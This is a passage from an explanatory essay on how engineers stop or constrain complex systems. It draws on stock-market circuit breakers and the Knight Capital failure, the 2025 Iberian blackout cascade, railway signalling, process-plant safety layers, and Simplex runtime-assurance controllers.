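The halts interfered with exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. If a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares inside it, which closes the gap. That morning many of those shares had stopped trading or had not yet opened, so traders could not reliably value the basket or sell the shares in it. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each halt may have been reasonable for the share concerned, but together the halts prevented the trading that would have corrected the funds' prices.

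Researchers could use the 15-second rule to measure the effect fairly well, by comparing shares that stayed at the edge of their band just long enough to trigger a halt with shares that moved back inside just in time. If the second group recovered as quickly and its prices were no more erratic, the halts did little good. The test would miss the damage to funds, because a fund suffers when the shares it holds are halted, even if the fund itself keeps trading.

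### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, the second just seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, ending the session half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

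This looks like an especially strong case of the magnet effect, and the circuit breaker's design encouraged it. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was only two percentage points from a closure that would last until the next day, and anyone who wanted to sell had just had 15 minutes to consider that. In the US, the second threshold is six points below the first and triggers only another 15-minute pause. Chinese shares also move more from day to day, so a 5% fall is less unusual there than in the US.

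But investors had other reasons to sell, including weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 11 January, with the breaker gone, the index fell about 5% again. A more informative test would compare the mainland and Hong Kong shares of Chinese companies listed in both markets, because Hong Kong had no such breaker. If the mainland shares fell faster as the index's loss approached 5% and 7%, the thresholds were probably responsible. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

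### The United States in March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. The index ended the first two of those days down 7.6% and 9.5%, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020).

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls were large and seemed to accelerate toward the threshold, which suggests a magnet effect. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's assessment that, on three of the four days, the market steadied near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. On 16 March, the market stayed near that level until noon, but its loss later almost doubled. These observations don't separate the effect of the halts from the effect of the news, which was changing by the hour.

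A market-wide halt stops trading in every US share at once, so researchers have no unaffected US shares for comparison and must use other days with similar falls or markets in other countries. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change around the halts with the change in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, with more purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

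Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, is more favourable to circuit breakers. It found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. Traders also traded less aggressively just before each halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The WFE's members operate these breakers, so its findings need independent support, although they rest on detailed trading records.

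Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen and colleagues tested their model against E-mini data from 2013 to 2020. As predicted, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the nearest threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer the market came. Falling markets tend to be more volatile anyway, so the evidence would be more convincing if it included a comparison with equally large falls that had no threshold nearby. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working in March 2020, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

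### Is there a magnet effect?

The most direct evidence against a magnet effect comes from short halts in single shares. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading became slower and less aggressive as the price approached the trigger. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a similar slowdown before Chinese shares reached their daily price limits. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, find that researchers still disagree about circuit breakers after nearly three decades of study.

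Some of the disagreement may come from treating all halts as alike. A trader has little reason to rush to trade before a two-minute halt in one share, but much more reason if the whole market will close until the next day. That would fit both Clapham's results and the events in China. The March 2020 halts are harder to classify because they covered the whole market but lasted only 15 minutes.

Regulators can weaken the effect by shortening the halt or by setting the threshold well outside ordinary price movements, which also reduces false alarms. They could also make the trigger harder to predict. According to Draus and Van Achter, Subrahmanyam suggested in 1995 that exchanges randomise their halts. Traders would then have no particular price at which they all had to get out, although cautious ones might start selling earlier. Chen prefers a trigger that responds to signs of disorderly trading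 instead of the price alone. Stop Logic is an example, and its brief pause has a better record than the Chinese thresholds. *Breaking news*, an analysis of E-mini prices, likewise warns that simple, transparent rules can create bad incentives and keep prices from reflecting news.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. Orders meant for the new software activated that function, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with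 about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it built up evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. The loss might have been even smaller, because a firm can sell a small unwanted position more easily than a large one. Disconnecting the program would not have reversed the trades already made.

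Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alarms. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the program, so staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because the old function then started on those servers too.

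Stopping Knight's program would have been much safer than stopping a market. The program could not anticipate a stop, so it would not have traded faster as a limit approached. An AI system that can anticipate a stop is harder to stop safely. Other firms could have kept trading, so investors would not have been locked in, and Knight could have sold its unwanted shares in a working market. Stopping the program would also have removed the cause of the trouble, whereas a market-wide halt stops everyone, including the buyers whose orders would bring prices back to normal.

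A firm-level stop is also easier to evaluate than a market-wide halt. Knight's program sent orders that no customer had asked for. These were clearly errors, and each minute without them would have been a gain. A 7% fall in an index might be a panic or a correct response to terrible news, and if the response is correct, a halt only delays the adjustment. Stopping a firm can still do harm if other traders depend on that firm for most of their buying and selling, but Knight's program was disrupting the market that morning.

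### Price bands

Exchanges also use graded measures that restrict trading without stopping it. A price band, for example, lets people keep trading at prices within a set range. This reduces the fear of being locked in but does not remove it, because a seller at the bottom of the range may find no buyers.

Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market with 1,000 traders and one share worth 10,000. For a time, 15% of all orders turned by mistake into immediate sales. With rules too loose to have any effect, the price fell by about 2,050. The researchers then compared a price band with a halt, using the same permitted price change over the same period:

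| Permitted change | Measured over | Fall with a price band | Fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 time steps | 315 | 315 |
| 20 | 2,000 time steps | 302 | 207 |
| 100 | 1,000 time steps | 2,000 | 1,222 |

The band and the halt worked equally well in the first case. In the other two, the band moved down before old orders reached their 10,000-step expiry. Unfilled sell orders piled up at each successive limit and stopped the price from rising again. When Mizuta and Yagi cancelled orders outside the band instead of moving them to its edge, the band did about as well as the halt in the middle case.

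The simulation favours halts in one respect, because its mistaken orders stop at a fixed time whether or not the market is open. Each minute of a halt therefore leaves less time for them to affect prices. Real bad news does not expire on a schedule. Mizuta and Yagi restrict their conclusion to erroneous orders in individual shares.

Futures exchanges combine bands and halts. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes limits at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% during US trading hours, and a two-minute pause after a move of 3.5% within an hour. The pause depends on the speed of the move, while the limits depend on the size of the fall.

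### Slowing traders down

*High-frequency traders* use programs that place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. In *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016) simulated a market where high-frequency traders operate alongside slower investors. They defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present, at a rate of four to five per run of 1,200 one-minute sessions.

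In normal times, most of the fast traders' orders waited in the market for someone to trade with. During a crash, 83% of their sell orders used up other people's buy orders, compared with 11% normally. But the fast traders also helped the price recover, because large price moves drew many of them in and their orders soon split evenly between buying and selling.

The researchers tested two kinds of circuit breaker:

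| Rule | Volatility | Average length of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker | 0.016 | 7.1 minutes |
| Five-minute halt after a 5% move | 0.010 | 13.3 minutes |
| Five-minute halt before a 5% move can take place | 0.005 | No crashes |

A halt after the price had fallen lengthened the crash by about six minutes, including the five minutes of the halt. The halt kept out the traders who would have restored the price. Jacob Leal and Napoletano call its effect on volatility negligible, but volatility fell from 0.016 to 0.010, which looks like too large a drop to be chance.

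The early halt did much better, but it removed crashes partly by definition, since a crash required a 5% fall and the rule forbade one. The simulated traders also never anticipate a halt, so the model can't produce a magnet effect, and a real market might do worse under either rule.

Jacob Leal and Napoletano also tested three ways of discouraging very fast trading: a fee for cancelling orders, a tax on trades, and a minimum resting time, which is how long an order must stay in the market before the trader can cancel it. All three made crashes rarer and reduced volatility, but made the remaining crashes last longer. The tax had the smallest effect on stability. A regulator has to decide whether a few long crashes are better than many short ones, which depends on how much harm people suffer while prices are wrong.

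### Batch auctions

Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a trader can make money by being slightly faster than a rival. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carrying out all the matching trades at a single price, so that a trader who was a millionth of a second faster would rarely gain anything. They found that price gaps between E-mini futures and a fund tracking the same index lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 thousandths in 2011. The profit from each gap had not shrunk, and traders had spent heavily on speed to compete for it.

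Batch auctions also avoid the magnet effect because they run on a schedule. A threshold worked better than a schedule for the randomly drifting machine, but the machine drifted the same way under either rule. Traders rush to trade before the price reaches a threshold, which pushes the price toward it. With an auction every tenth of a second, a falling price does not bring the next auction closer, and nobody waits long to trade.

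An auction can't supply missing buyers, however. If someone tries to sell 75,000 contracts when there are orders to buy only 1,050, the price will still collapse over successive auctions. Holding an auction open longer gives buyers more time to arrive, which is why exchanges often restart trading with an auction after a halt.

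## When switching off one part destabilises the rest: evidence from power grids and railways

Disconnecting Knight's program would have left the rest of the market working. A power plant is harder to disconnect safely, because it can help keep the grid's voltage and frequency within the range that other plants tolerate. When a plant disconnects to protect itself, the others lose that help, and some may come close enough to their own limits to disconnect too. Such a cascade blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

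### How a grid keeps its frequency and voltage steady

The current in European grids alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz), and conventional generators rotate in step with it. If customers use more power than the generators supply, the difference comes from the rotating machines' energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Some generators respond by raising their output in proportion to the fall. Slower reserves then bring the frequency back to 50 Hz, much as integral action returns a car to its set speed.

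Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A conventional generator can do either, and its automatic regulator typically responds within a few hundred milliseconds. Long lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltages tend to rise when the grid as a whole is lightly loaded. Operators can also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

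Grids also have all-or-nothing protections. An overvoltage relay disconnects a plant when the voltage gets high enough to endanger the plant's equipment, regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. *Load shedding* protects the grid as a whole by cutting off groups of customers in stages as the frequency falls, until demand matches supply again.

### How one disconnection causes the next

Suppose five plants are absorbing reactive power in an area where the voltage is already high. Each disconnection raises the voltage at the remaining plants by 2 kilovolts (kV). Plant A disconnects because of a fault. The other four plants differ in how close their voltages are to their relays' thresholds.

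| Plant | Margin before A disconnects | Total rise when its turn comes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 kV | 2 kV | Disconnects |
| C | 3.5 kV | 4 kV | Disconnects |
| D | 5.5 kV | 6 kV | Disconnects |
| E | 7.5 kV | 8 kV | Disconnects |

All five plants are lost even though every relay works as its owner intended. Plant E could have withstood the loss of any three of the others. If B's relay had been set 1 kV higher, B would have stayed connected, and so would C, D and E. One badly set relay can therefore determine whether a fault stays local.

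Speed matters too. Suppose the relays wait for one second before acting, and nearby generators can lower the voltage by 1 kV within that second. The net rise after A's disconnection is then only 1 kV, and B stays connected. If B's relay acts instantly, the same generators respond too late. A local shutdown is safe for the rest of the system if, for every unit still running,

disturbance from the loss − correction that arrives in time < remaining margin

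*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) turns this idea into a method for checking a grid in advance. For each possible event, the method calculates the voltage rise at every relay and divides it by that relay's margin. If the result stays below 1 for all the remaining plants, the paper's model rules out a second disconnection. In simulated tests, no plant that the method classed as safe tripped within the period it covered.

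### Half an hour of corrections

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Specialists from Austria and Hungary, two countries the blackout did not affect, led the work.

The trouble began with two oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth. The first, at 0.63 Hz, started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. The second, at about 0.2 Hz, ran from 12:19 to 12:22. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's transmission grid operator, Red Eléctrica, traces the first oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, and probably to a fault in the plant's controls.

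The operators damped both oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports. Both measures also raised the voltage, because the extra lines supplied reactive power and the lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. These were sensible responses to the immediate problem, but they left the grid less able to deal with high voltage.

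Red Eléctrica then tried to bring in another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage. The plant it chose needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00, but the blackout came at 12:33.

### Ninety seconds

At 12:32:00 the voltage on the main 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, and there were no notable oscillations. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). These plants operated at a *fixed power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha estimate that the reduction in output cut this absorption by about 100 megavars (Mvar), a unit of reactive power. The voltage rose, and small solar installations, many of them on rooftops, probably began to disconnect.

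The main events followed quickly, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and the panel's earlier factual report, which Modern Power Systems summarises:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
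| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, so the voltage rose further when they disconnected. The next large group disconnected 19 seconds later, and the group after that only about a second later. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, about 31,500 MW of demand. Restoring it took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

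The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts an overvoltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds (*Informe final sobre el apagón*, 2026, a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report), so by that measure Spain had no overvoltage incident that day.

### Why voltage control failed

A plant with a fixed power factor has no feedback loop for voltage, because its reactive power does not respond to voltage. Spanish rules at the time did not require most renewable plants to control voltage, although the technology could do so. Conventional generators had to help control voltage, but several delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules set no required response speed and no financial penalty for falling short.

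The shunt reactors might have offset some of this. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was in use, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the rise.

More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some commentators instead blamed the blackout on a lack of *inertia*, the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, which slows changes in frequency. The panel's simulations indicate that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia. This fits the sequence of events, since the frequency began its steep fall only after the voltage had caused many plants to disconnect.

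The damage a disconnection does depends on the state of the grid. Albustami and Taha simulated a large artificial network and applied changes like those in Spain: connecting lines, cutting exports and reducing renewable output. In 57 runs of the original network and its variants, at most four plants disconnected and the area never separated from its neighbours. To reproduce the Iberian mechanism, they had to stress the network by adding plants with fixed power factors, running fewer conventional generators and cutting exports.

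### Which disconnections came too early

The Granada transformer disconnected when the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, which is within the normal European range. But its relay measured the voltage on the plant side of the transformer, where the grid runs at about 220 kV. A transformer's ratio can be adjusted, but each step typically takes at least half a minute. If the ratio is still set for an earlier, lower voltage, the voltage on the plant side can become too high while the main grid's voltage is normal. Red Eléctrica reports a similar case from that morning, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV in five minutes in some places and two transformers supplying the railway disconnected although the main grid was within its limits.

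Other disconnections were clearly premature. Digital Substation reports that at least ten did not comply with the applicable requirements. Some relays had thresholds below the permitted level, and some measured voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid and acted instantly, without the short delay that would have let brief peaks pass.

Later in the cascade, plants could disconnect without breaking any rule. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. For older plants, this left no margin between the highest permitted operating voltage and the voltage at which they could disconnect. Correcting the faulty relays would have slowed the cascade and might have stopped it, but it would not have added that margin.

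Investigators can't sort every disconnection into one group or the other. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors* that some owners said they kept no record of why their generators had tripped.

The companies involved also disagree about who was to blame. Red Eléctrica (2025) attributes three of the generation losses to defective trips. In an analysis for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, the research institute EPRI puts more weight on the weak damping of the oscillations and on shared substations that disconnected many plants at once. Each account suits whoever produced or paid for it. The panel's account is more trustworthy because it identifies weaknesses on both sides, although many panel members came from grid operators.

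### Load shedding in 2025 and 2021

Load shedding worked as designed on 28 April 2025 but did not prevent the blackout. It responds to low frequency, so it started only when the cascade was well under way. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and the voltage was already too high. Where customers have solar panels, disconnecting a neighbourhood can remove generation along with demand.

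Four years earlier, the same kind of protection had probably prevented a collapse in the same two countries. On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France caused faults on two parallel 400 kV lines that carried power toward Spain. The operators ordered a cut in Spain's imports after the first line failed, but the second failed before the cut took effect. A third line then overloaded and disconnected at 16:36:37, and the remaining links disconnected within four seconds.

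Spain and Portugal suddenly lost about 2,450 MW of imports. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021) reports that frequency fell at about 0.6 Hz per second to a low of 48.68 Hz. At that rate, the fall from 50 Hz takes just over two seconds. Feedback control saturated and was also too slow, because the two countries' fast reserves totalled 430 MW, less than a fifth of the lost imports, and had up to 30 seconds to respond.

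Load shedding made up the shortfall by disconnecting 4,872 MW of demand, and 2,302 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants also stopped. The frequency soon recovered to near 50 Hz. Operators reconnected the two countries to the rest of Europe at 17:09 and restored customers in steps of at most 200 MW so that no step would upset the balance again. The last customers in Spain had power back about two hours after the separation, according to ENTSO-E (2021).

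The load shedding was almost certainly needed. Generators totalling 3,764 MW also disconnected during the incident, more than the lost imports. Without a large and almost immediate cut in demand, the frequency would have kept falling until many more generators disconnected.

Cutting demand directly corrected the power shortage in 2021, but it tended to worsen the high voltage that was the original problem in 2025. Planners also design load shedding for the grid as a whole. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) calls for spreading load-shedding steps evenly across Europe so that they do not set off further disconnections. Nobody had coordinated the overvoltage relays in Spain in this way.

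The 2021 separation also shows how much the size of the remaining system matters. The rest of continental Europe suddenly had a surplus of about 2,500 MW, but its frequency rose by only 0.06 Hz. The Iberian frequency fell more than 20 times as far, partly because generators there disconnected.

There were also warnings in 2021, when the Iberian grid separated from the rest of the continental European grid. A minute after the separation, the voltage in northern Spain reached 451 kV. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, urged operators and regulators to check that small generators met the rules for staying connected.

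### What the panel recommends

The panel made 23 recommendations in 2026, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts 13 that deal directly with the causes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets them out in detail. Several would reduce the disturbance or speed up the correction:

- Generators should respond to voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping a fixed power factor.
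- Shunt reactors should switch on automatically.
- Plants should change their output more gradually.

Other recommendations from the panel would widen the margin. Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do, and grid operators should check the plants' relay settings. New small solar installations should be able to stay connected during brief periods of high voltage. The panel also recommends that emergency plans respond to fast changes in voltage and that load shedding avoid cutting off neighbourhoods that are supplying power.

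The first of these changes looks the most valuable, because it makes plants that were adding to the disturbance oppose it. Red Eléctrica had already asked for the rules on renewable plants to change and was waiting for the regulator's approval when the blackout happened, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The panel's recommendations are voluntary, so Spain could face a similar wait again.

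### Railways

Perez calls the railway a "networked stop", because stopping one train affects the others on the line. Railway engineers plan for this. Signals divide the line into sections, and normally only one train may occupy a section. In a common design, a weak electric current runs through the rails of each section and holds a relay in position. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal behind the train turns red. A power failure or a broken rail usually has the same effect.

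Train brakes follow the same principle. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If the train comes apart or the pipe leaks badly, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. Since the 1890s, US law has required interstate trains to have brakes that the driver controls from the locomotive. Perez traces the legal history of stopping back to that rule.

These automatic stops would be dangerous if trains ran close together. A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,140 metres to stop. If the driver and the brakes take five seconds to respond, it covers another 200 metres first. The signals therefore have to warn the driver at least 1.34 km before the place where the train must stop. With that spacing, if a train halts unexpectedly, each train behind it can stop in time, though the queue of stationary trains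 may extend for many kilometres.

In the example of the five plants, B disconnected because its margin was smaller than the disturbance from a single loss. A railway reserves the full margin for every train before it enters the section. This reduces the number of trains that fit on the track, especially on fast lines, because at twice the speed the same train would need almost 5 km to stop.

A whole railway can stand still safely, at least for a few hours. During the blackout, passengers in Spain and Portugal were stranded on trains, The Sun reports, and people stuck in a hot carriage or a tunnel will eventually need help, but the trains did not have to keep moving to avoid a collision. If every plant on a grid disconnects, however, the result is a blackout, even if each plant disconnects safely. A grid therefore can't make disconnection the default response to every fault. Its plants have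 to stay connected through small disturbances, and when one can't, enough of the others have to respond within seconds.

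## Designs that combine regulation with a shutdown layer

Feedback and shutdown fail in different circumstances, so engineers rarely rely on only one. Feedback corrects frequent small deviations with little disruption, but it can't help when it has saturated or the controller has failed. A shutdown can still help in those cases, but it is too disruptive to use against every disturbance. In a combined design, the normal controller keeps the system well inside its limits, and a *safety layer*, a separate mechanism that overrides the controller, acts only when the system gets close to those limits.

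### Separate layers in process plants

A petrol depot might use a gauge and a controller to fill a tank to the right level, and a separate switch near the top that stops the flow if the petrol gets that high.

The safety layer needs its own sensor because a stuck gauge shared with the normal controller would give both layers the same wrong reading. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, notes that the normal controller's tasks can include shutdown. The separate layer shuts down the plant when that controller or its gauge has failed.

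If the control and shutdown layers fail independently, engineers can multiply their small failure probabilities. Suppose a tank's normal control fails once every 10 years on average. The high-level switch also breaks about once every 10 years, but a broken switch has no effect during normal operation, so it stays broken until someone tests and repairs it.

| How often staff test the switch | Share of the time it is broken | Overfills if the failures are independent | Overfills if 1 control failure in 20 also disables the switch |
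|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.4% | One in 2,400 years | One in 185 years |
| Yearly | 5% | One in 207 years | One in 104 years |
| Every 10 years | 37% | One in 27 years | One in 25 years |

A shared cause matters most at the best-run site, where it makes overfills 13 times as frequent. Testing the switch more often can't make overfills rarer than one every 200 years while the shared cause remains.

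Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* lists possible shared causes, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures, and suggests physically separating the parts.

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had both a regulation layer and a shutdown layer. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck. The high-level switch should have stopped the flow but was not working. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, starting a fire that lasted five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) reports that the gauge had stuck repeatedly since August. The switch needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, and the supplier had not communicated this.

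The two faults were mechanically unrelated, but whenever the gauge stuck, the tank depended on the switch alone. Separate hardware gives little protection if a site's staff tolerate a fault in one layer and don't know what the other needs to work.

### The Simplex architecture

A high-level switch can only stop the flow, but some systems need a safety layer that can take over control. The *Simplex architecture* provides one by pairing a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one.

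In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. One sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, while another is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The computer runs the fast program first and checks that the list is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, it uses the slow program instead. A verified component also prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items. The final list is therefore correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

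Simplex judges each command by the state it would lead to, because in a physical system it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. A decision rule predicts that state before the command takes effect. If the trusted controller could still recover from it, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

The rule depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the trusted controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. If a car is too close to a wall to stop in time, its state is admissible until it hits the wall, but it is not recoverable.

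Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The trusted controller can bring a system to a safe state without shutting it down, for example by parking a car, flying an aircraft in a circle or keeping a spacecraft in a safe orbit. This makes Simplex useful for systems that are unsafe with the power off.

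Simplex also needs the trusted controller to be independent of the complex one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A fault in a computer that both controllers share could disable the trusted one as well. *S3A* (2012) uses a version with the trusted controller and the decision rule on a separate chip, and applies it to defend against malware that has infected the complex controller.

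### A braking example

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the decision rule with a car driving straight at a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and suppose the car can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s². It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if

2d − v² ≥ 0

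The car starts at rest, 1.75 metres from the wall, and the untrusted controller commands full acceleration throughout. Ten times a second, the decision rule calculates where the car would be after another tenth of a second of acceleration.

After 1.3 seconds, the car is moving at 1.3 m/s, is 0.905 metres from the wall and needs 0.845 metres to stop. If the trusted controller waited another tenth of a second, the car would be 0.77 metres from the wall and need 0.98 metres to stop. The controller therefore brakes at full force, and the car stops 6 centimetres from the wall.

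The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the rule assumes, the car hits the wall at about 0.25 m/s. A careful designer would therefore base the rule on the weakest plausible brakes.

### Calculating the recoverable region

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's. For the others, engineers use *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state a system could reach from a given set of starting states.

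In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate which states are recoverable for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They first prove that the trusted controller is stable in a small region around the path. Then they take a box of other possible states, covering a range of positions and headings, and calculate all the ways the robot could move from there under the trusted controller. If all of these movements stay within the limit and end in the small region, the whole box is recoverable. If not, they split the box and test the pieces.

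The computer has to enclose curved sets of states in simpler shapes, and the extra space this adds can build up from step to step. The calculated region therefore tends to be smaller than the real one, which is safe but makes the robot switch controllers earlier than necessary. Jäger and colleagues reduce the problem by calculating the region separately for different path curvatures, so that the robot uses only the results for the bends just ahead. They also allow several trusted controllers, since one may be able to recover where another can't.

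Most of this work happens before the robot moves. The decision rule takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. It kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a physical robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Looking one step ahead was enough in simulations that used the same equations as the proof. The researchers used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead a real robot has to look.

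The alternative is to simulate the recovery during operation. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually compares the predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

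Preventing collisions came third in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers asked test pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided to treat an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

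Simulating the recovery during operation also allows the use of an unverified backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. The backup must propose a complete plan that ends somewhere safe. If its latest plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16s and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collide. This guarantee requires trustworthy checking software and an accurate model of the aircraft.

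### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

The car in the braking example switches instantly from full acceleration to full braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and strains the machinery. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler intervention by measuring how far the state is from the edge of the recoverable region and limiting how quickly that margin may shrink.

For the car, the margin is h = 2d − v². If the car accelerates at u, the margin changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). Suppose the designer allows it to shrink by no more than 2h per second. Then

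−2v(1 + u) ≥ −2h, so u ≤ h/v − 1

As the margin gets smaller, so does the permitted acceleration. At a speed of 1 m/s, when the untrusted controller demands full acceleration, the two designs respond like this:

| Distance to the wall | Simplex | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Full acceleration | Full acceleration |
| 1.25 m | Full acceleration | Half acceleration |
| 1 m | Full acceleration | Constant speed |
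| 0.75 m | Full acceleration | Half braking |
| 0.5 m | Full braking | Full braking |

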